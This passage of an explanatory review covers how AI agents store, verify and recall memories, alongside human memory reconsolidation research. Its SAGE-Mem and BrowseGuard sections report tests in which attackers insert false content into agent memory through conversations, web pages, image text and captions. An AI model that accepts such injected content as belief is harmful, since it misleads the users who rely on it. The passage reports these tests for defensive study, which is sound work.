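Rules that require independent sources work only if the software can recognise a copy. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, tested this on four models, including Claude Opus 5, using teams of six agents that read invented sources and shared a memory. Three of the rules tested, including the simpler rule from the GovMem study, checked for independent sources and had to detect copying mainly from similar wording.

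All three rules rejected every word-for-word copy of a false claim. When the researchers reworded the copy, the rules usually admitted the false claim, and a model that later answered questions from the shared memory repeated it in 65 to 72 percent of trials. Across the whole test, the rules admitted 12 to 33 percent of false claims but only 5 to 13 percent of true ones. They probably rejected so many true claims because many had only one source in these scenarios.

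A different rule did better by storing claims as fact only if they came from sources labelled as authoritative. It admitted 12 to 16 percent of false claims and 13 to 48 percent of true ones. But it depended on the labels. When the researchers labelled a reworded copy of a false claim as an official register, the model repeated the claim in 70 percent of trials.

Li and colleagues also tried an ideal rule with perfect information about which sources were copies. It rejected every copy, reworded or not. But when a second source independently made the same false claim, it admitted the claim 95 percent of the time. The true and false claims in this comparison had the same kind of support, so no rule that only counted independent sources could have told them apart. If a source is equally likely to make a claim whether the claim is true or false, its report should not change the odds that the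 claim is true.

Once a false memory was stored, the models repeated it in 97 to 99 percent of trials if nothing else in the store contradicted it. When the store also held one true memory that contradicted it, they gave the false answer alone in 15 percent of trials. This is a good reason to keep conflicting reports instead of merging them into one entry, although the comparison comes from a single type of scenario.

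### Does the memory follow from the record?

An agent can draw the wrong conclusion from reliable sources, so Liu and Zhao's DerivAudit framework tests whether a memory follows from the whole history available when the agent wrote it.

An agent can cite evidence for a memory, but the citations are often incomplete. Liu and Zhao examined 400 memories written from two collections of long conversations. The cited passages were insufficient for 42.5 percent of the memories from one collection and 51 percent from the other. In about 60 percent of these cases, a search of the earlier conversation found the missing support. For example, a note about a user's new job in Boston might cite the message that mentions the job but not the one that mentions the city. A check limited to the cited messages could reject this note even though it is correct.

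Citations can also make a false memory look well supported. An agent might store the note "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" and accurately cite the parts of the history that show the user moved and got a job. But the note also needs evidence that the job caused the move. DerivAudit breaks a memory into all the claims and connections that must hold for the memory to be true, and counts it as supported only if the history supports every one.

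In one example from the test, a woman named Sharon Brown hopes to set up a sports academy and, separately, has supportive friends. The agent wrote that she is actively building the academy with their support, treating her hope as something she was already doing and her friends' general support as support for the academy.

Liu and Zhao then tested whether language models could catch such errors before the agent stored them. Of the 391 memories with a clear label, 313 were supported by the history and 78 were not. The labels came mainly from AI models, but human checkers agreed with 96 percent of a sample.

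When Qwen3-30B-A3B checked the memories against their citations, it admitted about 283 of the supported ones and 66 of the unsupported ones, so the unsupported share fell only from 20 percent to 19 percent. A supported memory had a 90.4 percent chance of passing and an unsupported one an 84.6 percent chance, so passing multiplied the odds of support by only 1.07. In the earlier example, an independent forum report multiplied the odds by four.

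The next table gives the unsupported share of the admitted memories for three models. Without any check, it would be 19.9 percent.

| Checking model | Citations only (%) | Wider history (%) | Wider history, checking each part (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 18.9 | 18.3 | 17.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 16.6 | 16.5 | 13.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.0 | 18.7 | 18.4 |

Even in the best result, the average admitted memory falls below the 0.90 threshold. Giving the models more of the conversation mainly helped them keep valid memories that had incomplete citations. Gemma, for instance, admitted 58 percent of these when given only the citations and 95.5 percent when given the wider history.

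The models seem to have accepted unsupported conclusions because the conversations contained plausible facts. In a controlled test, Liu and Zhao spread such facts across several conversations and proposed memories that did not follow from them. Qwen caught only about one in ten. When they replaced the facts with irrelevant text of the same length, it accepted 0 to 10 percent of the same memories, down from 65 to 88 percent.

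Requiring more checks can also make a model reject supported memories. Liu and Zhao took supported memories and had the models verify four additional statements, all of them true. Qwen still accepted 98 percent of the memories, but Llama's rate fell from 97 to 36 percent and Gemma's from 93 to 3 percent. Each extra check gives the model another chance to wrongly reject a true statement, so requiring many checks could leave almost nothing stored.

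Even if this check worked perfectly, it would not establish that a memory is true, because the history can include a user's mistaken remarks.

### Keeping evidence without believing it

Since these checks are so unreliable, an agent might do better to keep uncertain claims without treating them as facts. *Before It Persists* (Pandey, 2026) describes SAGE-Mem, a memory system that does this for agents that handle both text and images. A first gate filters what enters memory. Observations that pass are stored as evidence, and a second gate promotes them to belief only if they have enough support, the support is independent and nothing conflicts with them. When the agent searches its memory for something to reason from, the search also takes each memory's origin into account.

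Pandey tested SAGE-Mem on long conversations into which an attacker had inserted unsupported content. A comparison system that filtered memories only when retrieving them let all of the attacker's content into memory, while SAGE-Mem let in 0.4 percent. The share of retrievals contaminated by this content fell from 15.8 percent to at most 0.2 percent.

This protection made the agent less useful. In the conference abstract of *Before It Persists*, the agent scored 0.460 for completing legitimate tasks during an attack with SAGE-Mem and 0.642 with the comparison system, a loss of about 28 percent. Pandey's project page gives 0.418 and 0.655, a loss of about 36 percent. The page also lists another method, RSum, that let in the same share of false content as SAGE-Mem and scored 0.410 for legitimate tasks, so the test does not show that separating evidence from belief caused the protection.

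Web browsing was harder for SAGE-Mem. When web pages were designed to replace the agent's answer with a false one, the general version stored the false answer 64.5 percent of the time. Pandey then wrote a stricter policy for browsing, BrowseGuard, which blocked all 388 attempts, including paraphrased ones. BrowseGuard barely changed the agent's task score, which was low both under attack (0.155) and without one (0.160).

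A broader test added attacks through text in images and through automatic image captions. An extended version of BrowseGuard reduced successful writes from 25.5 to 3.7 percent, but the agent's task score fell by about half, from 0.198 to 0.095. Attacks still affected retrieval 36.9 percent of the time, down from 56.4 percent. This is about ten times the rate of successful writes, perhaps because the agent can retrieve one bad memory many times, or because false content that never became a belief was still available as evidence.

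## Does recalling a memory open it to change in people?

Recalling a memory can change it. A person may strengthen the memory by practising it, or add a detail that comes up while recalling it. Many neuroscientists explain such changes by reconsolidation, the proposed process by which a recalled memory becomes unstable for a few hours and has to stabilise again. Several memory systems for AI agents are named after reconsolidation, but the evidence for it comes mainly from experiments with animals. Attempts to show it in people's memories of events have had mixed results, and many of the positive results have simpler explanations.

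### A fear memory in rats

The brain has to make new proteins to stabilise a new memory. If researchers block protein production in the right place soon after an animal learns something, the animal forgets it. On the traditional view, blocking protein production has no effect on a memory once it has stabilised.

Nader, Schafe and LeDoux (2000), in *Fear memories require protein synthesis in the amygdala for reconsolidation after retrieval*, found that recall could make a stable memory vulnerable again. They taught rats to fear a tone by pairing it with a foot shock. A day later, according to *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating*, they put the rats in an unfamiliar place and played the tone without the shock. Immediately afterwards, they injected anisomycin, a drug that blocks protein production, into the amygdala, a brain region critical for fear memories. When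 they played the tone again the next day, the rats seemed to have forgotten what it meant.

Rats that received the drug without first hearing the tone kept their fear, so the drug alone was not enough. Rats that received it six hours after the tone also kept their fear, which suggests that the memory had stabilised again by then. Giving the drug soon after the tone also reduced fear when the memory was 14 days old. Researchers had reported something similar in 1968, using an electric shock to the brain instead of a drug, but the finding had attracted little attention.

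A rat that shows no fear may have lost the memory, or it may be unable to retrieve it. Kiley and Parks (2022), in *Mechanisms of Memory Updating*, describe an experiment by Gisquet-Verrier and colleagues that supports the second explanation. Rats given a protein blocker at the reminder later seemed to have forgotten, but rats given it again at the test remembered. If a second dose brings the memory back, the first cannot have erased it. The drug may instead work like a change of surroundings, since animals and people often remember better when they are in the same state as when they learned something.

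### When should recall make a memory unstable?

Even supporters of the theory think that recall destabilises a memory only under certain conditions. They have proposed several, which Schroyens, Beckers and Luyten (2022) review in *Appraising reconsolidation theory and its empirical validation*.

| Condition | Proposal | Conflicting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Something at recall must differ from what the animal or person expects | Some studies report the effect after a reminder identical to the training |
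| Age | Older memories are harder to change | The limit fell between 3 and 7 days in one study and between 21 and 56 days in another; a third found no limit up to 45 days |
| Strength | Strong memories are harder to change | A shock of 0.8 milliamps counted as strong training in one study, and two shocks of 0.75 milliamps as weak training in another |
| Time | The treatment must come soon after recall | Estimates of the window range from one to six hours |

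Each condition has some experimental support, but none is precise enough to predict when a memory will change. For example, too little surprise may leave the memory stable and too much may create a separate memory, but nobody can say in advance how much is right. If an experiment fails, researchers can therefore conclude that the memory was too old or too strong, or that the reminder was not surprising enough. Schroyens and colleagues admit they have done this, and argue that the practice has made the theory almost impossible to refute.

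Many human studies also lack the comparisons needed to test the theory. For example, a good test would vary the time between the reminder and the treatment, and check memory both soon afterwards and a day later. One review that Schroyens and colleagues cite found that none of 168 human studies met all its criteria. Another, with slightly different criteria, found that two out of 91 did.

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2021), in *Is Reconsolidation a General Property of Memory?*, offer a more hopeful explanation for the failures. A simple fear memory depends on a fairly small circuit around the amygdala, while a memory of an event involves many areas of the brain, so interference after recall may miss the important areas or be too weak to affect them. Old memories may be especially hard to change because they rely more on the slow-learning outer layer of the brain. In one human study they cite,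 new learning after recall impaired memories that were one and seven days old, but not those that were 28 days old. This account is plausible, but until researchers can measure which circuits a treatment has reached, it is another way to explain away a negative result.

### Objects from the wrong list

Most drugs that block protein production are too toxic to give to people, so researchers usually have people recall something and then learn something new. They then test whether the new material disrupts the old memory or gets mixed into it.

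In a 2007 experiment, Almut Hupbach and colleagues had people memorise a set of objects. Two days later, some participants returned to the same room and described what they had done there, while others went to a different room and received no reminder. Both groups then learned a second set of objects. Two days after that, they tried to recall the first set. People who had received the reminder mistakenly included more objects from the second set than those who had not.

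When the researchers asked about the second set instead, the reminder did not make people include more objects from the first. If people were simply confusing the two sets, we might expect errors in both directions. The effect also appeared only after a delay, which is what we would expect if the old memory needs time to stabilise with its new contents.

Simon, Nadel and Gómez (2020) give an everyday example in *Parameters of Memory Reconsolidation*. Someone plays soccer with friends in a park in June and returns for another game in August, when there is watermelon. A year later, they may remember the watermelon as part of the June game. On this account, returning to the park brought back the June memory and opened it to new details.

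However, people in these experiments keep the original memory, which is quite different from a rat no longer fearing a tone. The reminder adds objects from the second set to their recall of the first, but Kiley and Parks note that it does not reduce how many objects from the first set they recall correctly.

Source confusion could also produce errors in one direction, even if the old memory stays stable. A reminder may bring the first day back to mind while people learn the second set, so that they associate the new objects with both days. They associate the old objects only with the first day, because the second day had not happened when they learned them. Sederberg and colleagues showed in 2011 that a mathematical model based on this idea could account for the results.

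A brain-imaging study that Simon and colleagues describe fits this explanation well. The researchers showed people pictures of scenes between the objects in the first set, but not between those in the second. When brain activity associated with the scenes reappeared just before an object in the second set, people were more likely to remember that object as part of the first set.

Returning to the first room may matter less than Hupbach's experiment suggested. Klingmüller and colleagues found the one-way errors only when the group without a reminder had moved to a drastically different room, and they found no evidence that returning to the first room reactivated the memory. Perhaps the new room helped that group keep the sets apart, rather than the familiar room opening the other group's memory to change.

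Kiley and Parks tested whether mood could have a similar effect. In each of two experiments, 64 students learned a list of 25 words, learned another list a day later, and tried to recall both on the third day. Every session was in the same room, so reconsolidation theory predicts one-way errors in every group. The researchers made some students sad by asking them to write about one of the worst events in their lives.

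In the first experiment, students whose mood stayed neutral put an average of 3.9 words from the second list into the first, and 2.4 from the first into the second. The difference was not significant in groups whose mood had changed. In the second experiment, where everyone began sad, the difference was significant only among students who stayed sad.

These results suggest that the reminder effect depends on a person's state as well as the place. However, in the second experiment, students who were sad for the first two days and neutral at the test had almost the same imbalance as those who were sad throughout, which a theory based on matching moods would not predict. Each group also had only 16 students, and mood did not affect how many words they recalled correctly. A supporter of reconsolidation could also argue that a change of mood made the reminder weaker.

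Simon and colleagues found another result that is hard to explain with the theory. They told students to remember half the objects in the second set and gave no instruction about the rest. Without a reminder, students often recalled the objects they had not been told to remember as part of the first set. This should not happen if an old memory stays closed to change unless something reactivates it. Poor memory of when they had seen those objects would explain the errors more easily.

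### Unlearning a fear

In 2010 Daniela Schiller and colleagues reported that a reminder could help people unlearn a fear. Participants learned to expect a mild electric shock when they saw a coloured square. A day later, the researchers showed them the square repeatedly without the shock. This treatment, called extinction, normally reduces fear, but the fear tends to return. One group saw the square as a reminder ten minutes before extinction, another saw it six hours before, and a third received no reminder. The next day, fear returned in the six-hour and no-reminder groups, but not in the ten-minute group.

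Lumen Learning's *Reconsolidation Therapy* explains why the six-hour group matters in this kind of experiment. If the reminder had prevented the fear from returning in that group too, there would be little reason to think that it worked by opening the memory for a limited time.

Later studies have had mixed results. *Postretrieval new learning does not reliably induce human memory updating via reconsolidation* (Hardwicke, Taqi and Shanks, 2016) cites two teams that failed to reproduce the effect. Chalkia and colleagues also failed in 2020, although they followed the original method closely. They then re-examined Schiller's data and found what Schroyens and colleagues describe as flawed processing and analysis. The original study is no longer strong evidence, but the question remains open because other teams have reported reduced fear in people and rodents.

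Even a reliable effect on fear would not show that people can lose or rewrite their memory of what happened. Hardwicke and colleagues point out that participants in these studies still knew which picture had come with a shock, whether or not they reacted to it with fear. *A reminder before extinction strengthens episodic memory via reconsolidation* reports another experiment, in which the reminder improved people's memory of items they had seen a day earlier.

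### Seven attempts to disrupt a sequence

Hardwicke and colleagues tried to reproduce one of the most influential results in humans, which Matthew Walker and colleagues published in 2003. Walker's participants learned to tap a five-digit sequence, such as 4-1-3-2-4, on a keyboard. The next day, they practised it briefly and then learned a new sequence. On the third day, their accuracy on the old sequence was about 57 percent lower than during the previous day's practice. People got better at the old sequence if they had learned the new one without practising the old one first, or if they had practised the old one but learned nothing new.

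The four direct replications had 64 participants in total, compared with 16 in the original group. One used the original team's software, and two made the task harder. Accuracy changed by no more than about 3 percent in any of the four, and the average decline was less than 1 percent. The accuracy data were 5.7 times as likely if the effect did not exist as if it did. This ratio fell to 2.1 when the researchers included an estimate from the original study, so the evidence against any effect is modest, though the evidence against an effect as large as 57 percent is very strong.

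Three further experiments, with 48 participants, used sequences of ten digits or letters, like phone numbers or passwords. People recalled the old sequence on the second day and then learned a new one. At the final test, the similarity of their answers to the old sequence averaged 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. The average was 0.49 for a group that had not recalled the old sequence on the second day.

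Hardwicke and colleagues suggest that recall helped to preserve the memory. That may be true, but people in the reminder groups also studied the old sequence again after recalling it, which could explain their higher score. The difference was also not statistically significant. The experiments do show that a reminder did not cause the extra forgetting that the theory predicts.

Walker and Robert Stickgold, another author of the original study, replied that differences in method might explain the failures. The replications tested people of a wider range of ages and at more varied times of day. Two used slightly different instructions, and in one, participants improved less overnight. Walker and Stickgold also pointed to two independent replications, almost two dozen supportive human studies and more than 900 animal studies.

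Hardwicke and Shanks answered this reply in *Proposed boundary conditions on memory reconsolidation will require empirical verification*, saying that neither age nor time of day was appreciably related to the results. Neither the two experiments with the original instructions nor the three with larger overnight improvements had found an effect. The supposed replications had used magnetic stimulation of the brain rather than new learning, and performance in them rose slightly instead of falling. Hardwicke and Shanks also doubted that many of the other studies had adequate controls.

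They answer each of the proposed differences well. A lack of surprise can't easily explain the failures either. Practising the whole sequence probably involved little surprise, but the original participants had practised it too.

### Recall or ordinary interference?

Learning something new can make older material harder to remember, even if people don't recall the older material first. To demonstrate reconsolidation, researchers therefore have to show that recall followed by new learning impairs the older memory more than new learning alone.

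van Schie, van Veen and colleagues (2017) made this comparison in *Modification of episodic memories by novel learning*, a replication of a 2013 study by Wichert and colleagues. They showed 96 students 60 pictures. A week later, the students recalled those pictures, learned 60 new ones, did both, or did neither. The next day, they saw all the pictures again, mixed with others, and said which had been in the original set. The accuracy score is the percentage of original pictures they recognised minus the percentage of other pictures they wrongly accepted.

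| What students did after a week | Accuracy score (%) | Pictures from the second set wrongly accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.4 | 5.1 |
| Recalled the original pictures | 73.2 | 6.3 |
| Learned new pictures | 66.0 | 13.1 |
| Recalled the original pictures, then learned new ones | 64.0 | 11.7 |

Students who learned new pictures did much worse than those who did not, whether or not they had recalled the original ones. Recalling the originals first lowered accuracy by only another two points, and students who did so wrongly accepted slightly fewer of the new pictures. The data were about twice as likely if recall did extra harm as if it did not, which is very weak evidence. The experiment did not confirm the original finding, but it was too small to rule out a modest effect.

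Other researchers have looked for the effect by comparing each person's performance with and without a reminder. Levy, Mika and colleagues (2018), in *Behavioral reconsolidation interference with episodic memory within-subjects is elusive*, found no effect in three experiments. Three more experiments, in *Behavioural reconsolidation interference not observed in a within-subjects design*, tested memory for stories and pairs of pictures and also found no effect.

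Other experiments suggest that recalling a memory does open it to change. Schwabe and Wolf (2009), in *New Episodic Learning Interferes with the Reconsolidation of Autobiographical Memories*, asked people to recall events from their own lives and then memorise a story. A week later, their participants' memory was worse for the neutral events but not the emotional ones. Memorising the story without recalling the events had no effect. In *Computer Game Play Reduces Intrusive Memories of Experimental Trauma via Reconsolidation-Update Mechanisms*, people who had watched distressing film clips had fewer unwanted memories of them if they saw a reminder and then played *Tetris*. Neither the reminder nor the game alone reduced these memories.

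These studies include the crucial comparison, so ordinary interference does not easily explain their results. But the *Tetris* study measured how often images came to mind, not whether people remembered the film correctly. The evidence makes it reasonable to think that recall followed by new learning sometimes changes a memory, but it does not establish that a separate biological process, with its own time window, causes the change in people's memories of events.

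### Recalling an event before hearing misinformation

Taking a memory test about an event can make people more suggestible when they later hear a false account of it. Jason Chan, Ayanna Thomas and John Bulevich reported this effect, called retrieval-enhanced suggestibility, in 2009, and some of the experiments on warnings involved people whom an earlier test had affected in this way. The effect is surprising because practising a memory usually strengthens it, which might be expected to help witnesses resist a false account.

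One explanation is that a test draws people's attention to certain details. Suppose a witness has just struggled to remember how a hijacker knocked out a flight attendant. If a written account then wrongly mentions a rag soaked in chloroform, the witness may read that sentence more carefully and remember the rag later. Gordon and Thomas found that people who had taken a test spent longer reading sentences with false details. When people did a second task while reading, the test no longer made them more suggestible.

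The other explanation is reconsolidation, in which recalling the event makes the memory unstable and the misinformation then damages or replaces part of it. In 2013 Chan and Jessica LaPaglia reported that misinformation impaired people's memory of a film if they had recalled the film first. But Kim and colleagues describe a later study that failed to replicate this when it measured correct recognition and false alarms separately.

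*The effect of testing can increase or decrease misinformation susceptibility* (Thomas, Gordon and colleagues, 2017) compared a test with a more direct way of attracting attention. In the first experiment, 132 students watched an episode of the television drama *24* and later read a partly false summary. A third took a test on the episode before reading. Another third took no test, but their summary had the key sentences in red and the key details underlined. The rest took no test and read a plain summary.

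On a final test immediately afterwards, when the summary had contained a false detail, the tested students gave it 34 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for students who read the marked summary and 23 percent for those who read the plain one. Marking the details therefore did about as much harm as a test, which fits the attention account.

In a second experiment, another 132 students took the final test 48 hours after reading the summary. The tested students no longer gave significantly more false answers than the others. They also remembered the episode better, and 60 percent of their answers were correct, compared with 46 percent for students who had read the plain summary without an earlier test. Thomas and colleagues suggest that the false details became less prominent over two days, while the benefits of practising the original memory lasted.

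The benefit to accuracy is convincing, but the change in suggestibility is less certain. Thomas and colleagues report that the effect of the delay on false answers differed significantly between the groups, but their test statistic (F = 2.95) corresponds to p = 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

In an earlier study, Chan and Langley found that tested people remained more suggestible after a week. Thomas and colleagues point out that those participants heard the misinformation as a recording, so they could not slow down to consider each detail. This does not fully explain the difference, because if extra attention to the false details causes the effect, listeners who cannot slow down should be less suggestible, not suggestible for longer. The length of the delay clearly isn't the only thing that matters.

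Reconsolidation is a poor explanation for most of these results. The theory concerns memories that have already stabilised, so its supporters usually recommend waiting at least a day before testing the theory. In the experiments by Thomas and colleagues, students recalled the episode immediately after watching it and read the summary a few minutes later. The original details also seem to survive. When Gordon and Thomas let people give more than one answer, those who had taken the earlier test remembered both the original and the later details better than those who had not. In a 2010 study, Thomas and colleagues warned people about the misinformation. The extra suggestibility disappeared, and the tested group remembered the event better than the untested group.

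## Should an agent re-check a memory each time it recalls it?

An agent usually shouldn't re-check a memory each time it recalls it. A check is worthwhile when a mistake would do real harm and the result could change what the agent does. Checking everything makes an agent slower and less useful, and an unreliable check can lead it to discard more true memories than false ones.

Whatever recall does to human memories, reading a text file does not alter it, so any change to an agent's memory at recall comes from software that someone designed. That software can do three quite different things:

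- It can check a memory before the agent uses it, for example by looking up version X of the library in a list of known security flaws.
- It can revise the content, so that "Version X is safe" becomes "Version X has a known flaw".
- It can change how easily the agent finds the memory next time, by altering its ranking or its links to other memories.

An agent gets new evidence about a memory only by checking it. If it revises a note without checking, it just rewords what it already believed. A memory's links and ranking don't show whether it is true.

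### Changing the links between memories

*Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes REALM, a system that stores people, events and facts as points in a network. REALM is inspired by reconsolidation, but recall changes only the links between these points. Each link has a type, such as causal, and a weight between 0 and 1. To answer a question, a language model picks some starting points and follows links outward. A memory at the end of a link with a high weight is more likely to be among the ten it uses.

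After each question, the model looks at the memories it recalled and may add, strengthen or weaken links among them. It gives each change a confidence c, which determines the new weight:

strengthen: w + c(1 − w)

weaken: w − c(w − w_min)

Here w_min is the lowest weight allowed. Strengthening a link of weight 0.5 with a confidence of 0.6 raises its weight to 0.8. The model's instructions forbid it from deleting links or editing memories at this stage. REALM can merge a new statement into an old memory, but it does so when the statement arrives.

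The table gives the percentage of correct answers on LoCoMo and on LongMemEval, another set of questions about long conversations.

| System | LoCoMo | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|
| Best competing system | 68.8 | 63.8 |
| REALM without link changes | 74.0 | 63.0 |
| REALM | 76.0 | 65.1 |

Most of REALM's lead on LoCoMo comes from other parts of the design. Going by the percentages, changing links added 31 correct answers on LoCoMo's 1,540 questions and ten on LongMemEval's 470. The LongMemEval gain may also be larger than real users would see. Each conversation there has only one question, so Song and colleagues had models write one to six practice questions about the part of the conversation that contained the answer. A real user's earlier questions might not be so relevant.

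These benchmarks test whether the agent finds an answer, not whether it corrects a false belief. The closest test is a group of 72 questions about facts that had changed during the conversation. Link changes raised the number of correct answers from 61 to 64, but the conversation itself contained the new values. MemProbe doesn't test this either, because its recall episodes never isolate the effect of recall. REALM could even reinforce a false memory. If the agent answers a question about the library with "Version X is safe", the model may judge that note useful and strengthen the links that lead to it.

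### When answers become new memories

Recall can also change what an agent remembers if the software saves the agent's answers. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*. Suppose an agent recalls an old product recommendation, repeats it to the user and saves the answer as a new record. The next search finds both records. After several rounds, copies of one claim fill the search results, and a correction has to compete with all of them.

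Four memory systems each received wrong answers to the same 190 questions, with each wrong answer taken from another question. In one condition, the system only stored the wrong answer. In another, it also retrieved the answer six times. In a third, it saved a new record after each of the six retrievals. Every system then received the same correction, followed by 30 queries during which it saved nothing.

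Their main measure, echo density, is the share of the search results that the old claim and its copies take up:

ED = Σ wᵣbᵣsᵣ / Σ wᵣ

For the record in position r, bᵣ is 1 if it descends from the old claim and 0 if not, and sᵣ is its similarity to that claim. The weight wᵣ = 1/log₂(r + 1) makes records nearer the top of the list count for more. If only the first of four results is an old record, the density is 0.39, and a list full of copies has a density close to 1.

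A second measure, resistance to correction, averages the fraction of the old claim's density that survives the correction and the old claim's share of the combined density of the claim and its correction. Li and colleagues also averaged echo density over the 30 later queries and scored how far the final answer leaned towards the old claim. The table gives ranges across the four systems, with DeepSeek V4 Flash generating the answers.

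| Measure | Stored once, or only read | Saved again six times |
|---|---|---|
| Echo density before the correction | 0.39–0.40 | 0.93 |
| Resistance to correction in search results | 0.45 | 0.76–0.79 |
| Average echo density over 30 later queries | 0.19–0.20 | 0.66–0.68 |
| Correct final answers (%) | 98 | 64–68 |
| Final answers repeating the old claim (%) | 0 | 19–23 |

Saving the results of each retrieval did a lot of harm, even though the correction was in the store, whereas reading a memory six times without saving did none. The harm persisted over 30 queries, which is less surprising than it sounds because nothing was added or removed in that time, and the queries did not represent separate sessions or months of use. The experiment also forced a new record after every retrieval, so it did not measure how often agents do this on their own. However, many of the wrong answers were easy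 to reject, such as "abstract art" for where a woman had moved from, and a believable falsehood might do more damage.

To reduce the problem, Li and colleagues used a method called FPA, which tracks the provenance of records. It groups records that descend from the same source and passes only one from each group to the answering model. Once a verified correction arrives, FPA withholds the records that the correction replaces. It also tells the model to prefer verified facts and checks the answer against them. The next table averages results from the harmless read-only condition and the condition in which the system saved its answers.

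| Version | Correct (%) | Repeats the old claim (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 82.5 | 10.6 |
| One record per source | 65.1 | 9.5 |
| Withhold replaced records | 82.0 | 1.0 |
| Both | 63.7 | 1.2 |
| Both, with verified facts given priority | 91.2 | 3.1 |
| Full method, with a final check | 92.0 | 2.8 |

Withholding replaced records almost entirely stopped the agent from repeating the old claim, but accuracy improved only when the software presented the verified answer. An agent can use a memory's source to decide what to stop believing, but it needs another source to learn what is true.

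### Why recall is not evidence

An agent's own answers are like the copied forum posts. The agent would repeat its note about version X whether or not the library was safe, so its answer should not change the odds. If it saved three such answers and counted each as an independent report, the odds would rise from 4:1 to 256:1 without any new evidence about the library.

An agent must never count recalling a claim as evidence for it. When it writes a new record from a recalled memory, it should keep the original source, and using a memory should not reset the date it was last checked. Frequent use is a fair reason to make a memory easier to find, but not to trust it more. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) recommends ranking memories partly by how long ago they were last verified and treating them as hypotheses until the agent has re-checked them.

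Recall can still lead to evidence. If the agent looks up version X in a vulnerability list, the entry counts as evidence because it depends on the state of the library. A user's silence is much weaker evidence, since most users would not notice a security flaw.

### Losing the signs that a fact was temporary

An agent that checks only some memories has to guess which ones may have expired, and its notes often omit signs that a fact was temporary. *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says, "I am working at Corvida." The agent stores "The user works at Corvida", which sounds more permanent. Adding a date only partly solves this, because it shows how old the statement is but not whether the user presented the job as temporary.

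The test used pairs of statements that differed only in the form of the verb. In 210 of 381 pairs, three models changed the "am working" form to the plain present and left the matching "work" statement alone. The reverse never happened. Among memory products, Mem0 made the same change in 49 of 128 such statements, Graphiti in 47 of 95 and Letta in 62 of 90. Mem0 also dropped "for now" from 91 of 128 notes. If a user says that the company's server is running version W for now, and the agent stores only that it "runs version W", the agent has no reason to ask again three months later.

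Panthi and colleagues tested whether the verb in a note affects later checks by giving models a dated note, a request, and a choice between acting on the note and asking the user to confirm it. GLM-5.2 acted without asking on 64 percent of "works" notes and 40 percent of "is working" notes. The gap was smaller for Gemini 3 Flash (46 and 39 percent) and reversed for Kimi K2.6 (58 and 66 percent). The verb made no difference for some other models. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 asked about every note that was at least a month old, while Gemma 4 31B never asked. The test did not measure whether asking prevented mistakes. The verb is therefore a useful clue for only some models, and only if the stored note still contains it.

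Keeping the user's exact words in a separate field worked better than relying on a summary. DeepSeek V4 Flash dropped the wording that marked a fact as temporary in 99 of 120 free-text notes, but every structured record it wrote kept the quotation, and GLM-5.2 again asked more often about temporary facts. Telling models to preserve the tense was less reliable, helping some of the models that wrote notes but making two worse. An empty field can also mislead models. All three tested became more confident that temporary facts still held when Graphiti's notes included "valid until: not set".

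### Returning to the log or the outside world

An agent that has kept its raw log can go back to the original words when a summary leaves something out. In *From Lossy to Verified*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) present TierMem, a system that does this. It splits the log into fixed pages and links each summary to the pages it came from. When a question arrives, a small model checks whether the relevant summaries are enough to answer it. If not, the system opens the linked pages and, if necessary, searches the rest of the log.

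| What the system reads | LoCoMo: correct (%) | LoCoMo: seconds per question | LongMemEval: correct (%) | LongMemEval: seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 75.5 | 1.2 | 67.8 | 5.4 |
| Log when needed (TierMem) | 85.1 | 6.8 | 75.2 | 10.0 |
| Log every time | 87.3 | 17.2 | 80.8 | 13.6 |

TierMem recovered most of the lost accuracy on LoCoMo and a little over half on LongMemEval. Zhu and colleagues report that it used 54 percent less input text on LoCoMo than reading the log every time, but including the text read by the small model reduces the saving to 46 percent. That model failed to open the log for 28 percent of the questions that needed it.

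TierMem checks whether a summary contains enough detail, not whether it is true. "Version X is safe" answers the user's question completely, so the system would probably not open the log. If it did, it would find that the recommendation came from a weak source, a forum user, but it would not find the security flaw.

An agent needs a source outside its memory to find out that a memory is wrong. In *When Nothing Announces the Change*, Ren and Zhang (2026) describe an agent that uses a phone number to find a friend's payment account, then remembers the account. The number later passes to someone else, and the agent isn't notified. Their system stores the facts that an answer depended on, such as who owned the number, along with a short program that looks them up again. If any fact has changed, the agent solves the task from scratch.

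The test used 700 tasks in simulated apps, with the underlying data changed halfway through. Resource use is measured by an index that combines app calls, model calls and the amount of text processed.

| Agent | Correct, data unchanged (%) | Correct after the change (%) | Cost per success after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 72.4 | 68.9 | 219 |
| Memory without checks | 83.4 | 18.4 | 379 |
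| Memory with checks | 80.7 | 70.6 | 163 |

Without checks, the agent did far worse than it would have with no memory. On tasks that required an action, it paid or messaged the wrong person, or made a similar mistake, in 143 of 849 attempts after the change. With checks, this happened once. But the system benefited from checks that the researchers wrote by hand for familiar kinds of task, and from app data that was always correct. On unfamiliar tasks, where a model had to write its own checks, the agent was right 56 percent of the time after the change, about the same as with no memory, but at a lower cost.

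Programming agents can readily re-check their memories because the code is there to consult. According to GitHub (2026), its Copilot assistant checks memories against the current code before using them and deletes them after 28 days. *EA-Graph* (2026) links each claim about a program to the files that supported it and withdraws the claim when those files change. For a user's preferences or plans, the only authoritative source may be the user, who will soon tire of repeated questions.

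### When a check is worth it

Wang and colleagues, who gave the example of the sixty-day-old shipping address, treat checking as a decision with its own price. In the simplest case, the check is always right. Let p be the probability that the memory is wrong, θ the harm from acting on a wrong memory, κ the cost of holding back, and c the cost of the check. An agent that checks pays c, and with probability p it finds an error and has to hold back. Otherwise it can act and risk an average loss of pθ, or hold back and lose κ. It should check when

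c + pκ < min(pθ, κ)

For the address, p is 0.28. If a check carries a penalty of 1 and holding back carries a penalty of 10, the average penalty from checking is 1 + 0.28 × 10 = 3.8, so checking is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong delivery is more than about 13.6. When checks are unreliable and a wrong delivery would do enough harm, the agent should hold back without checking, because even a reassuring result would leave too much risk.

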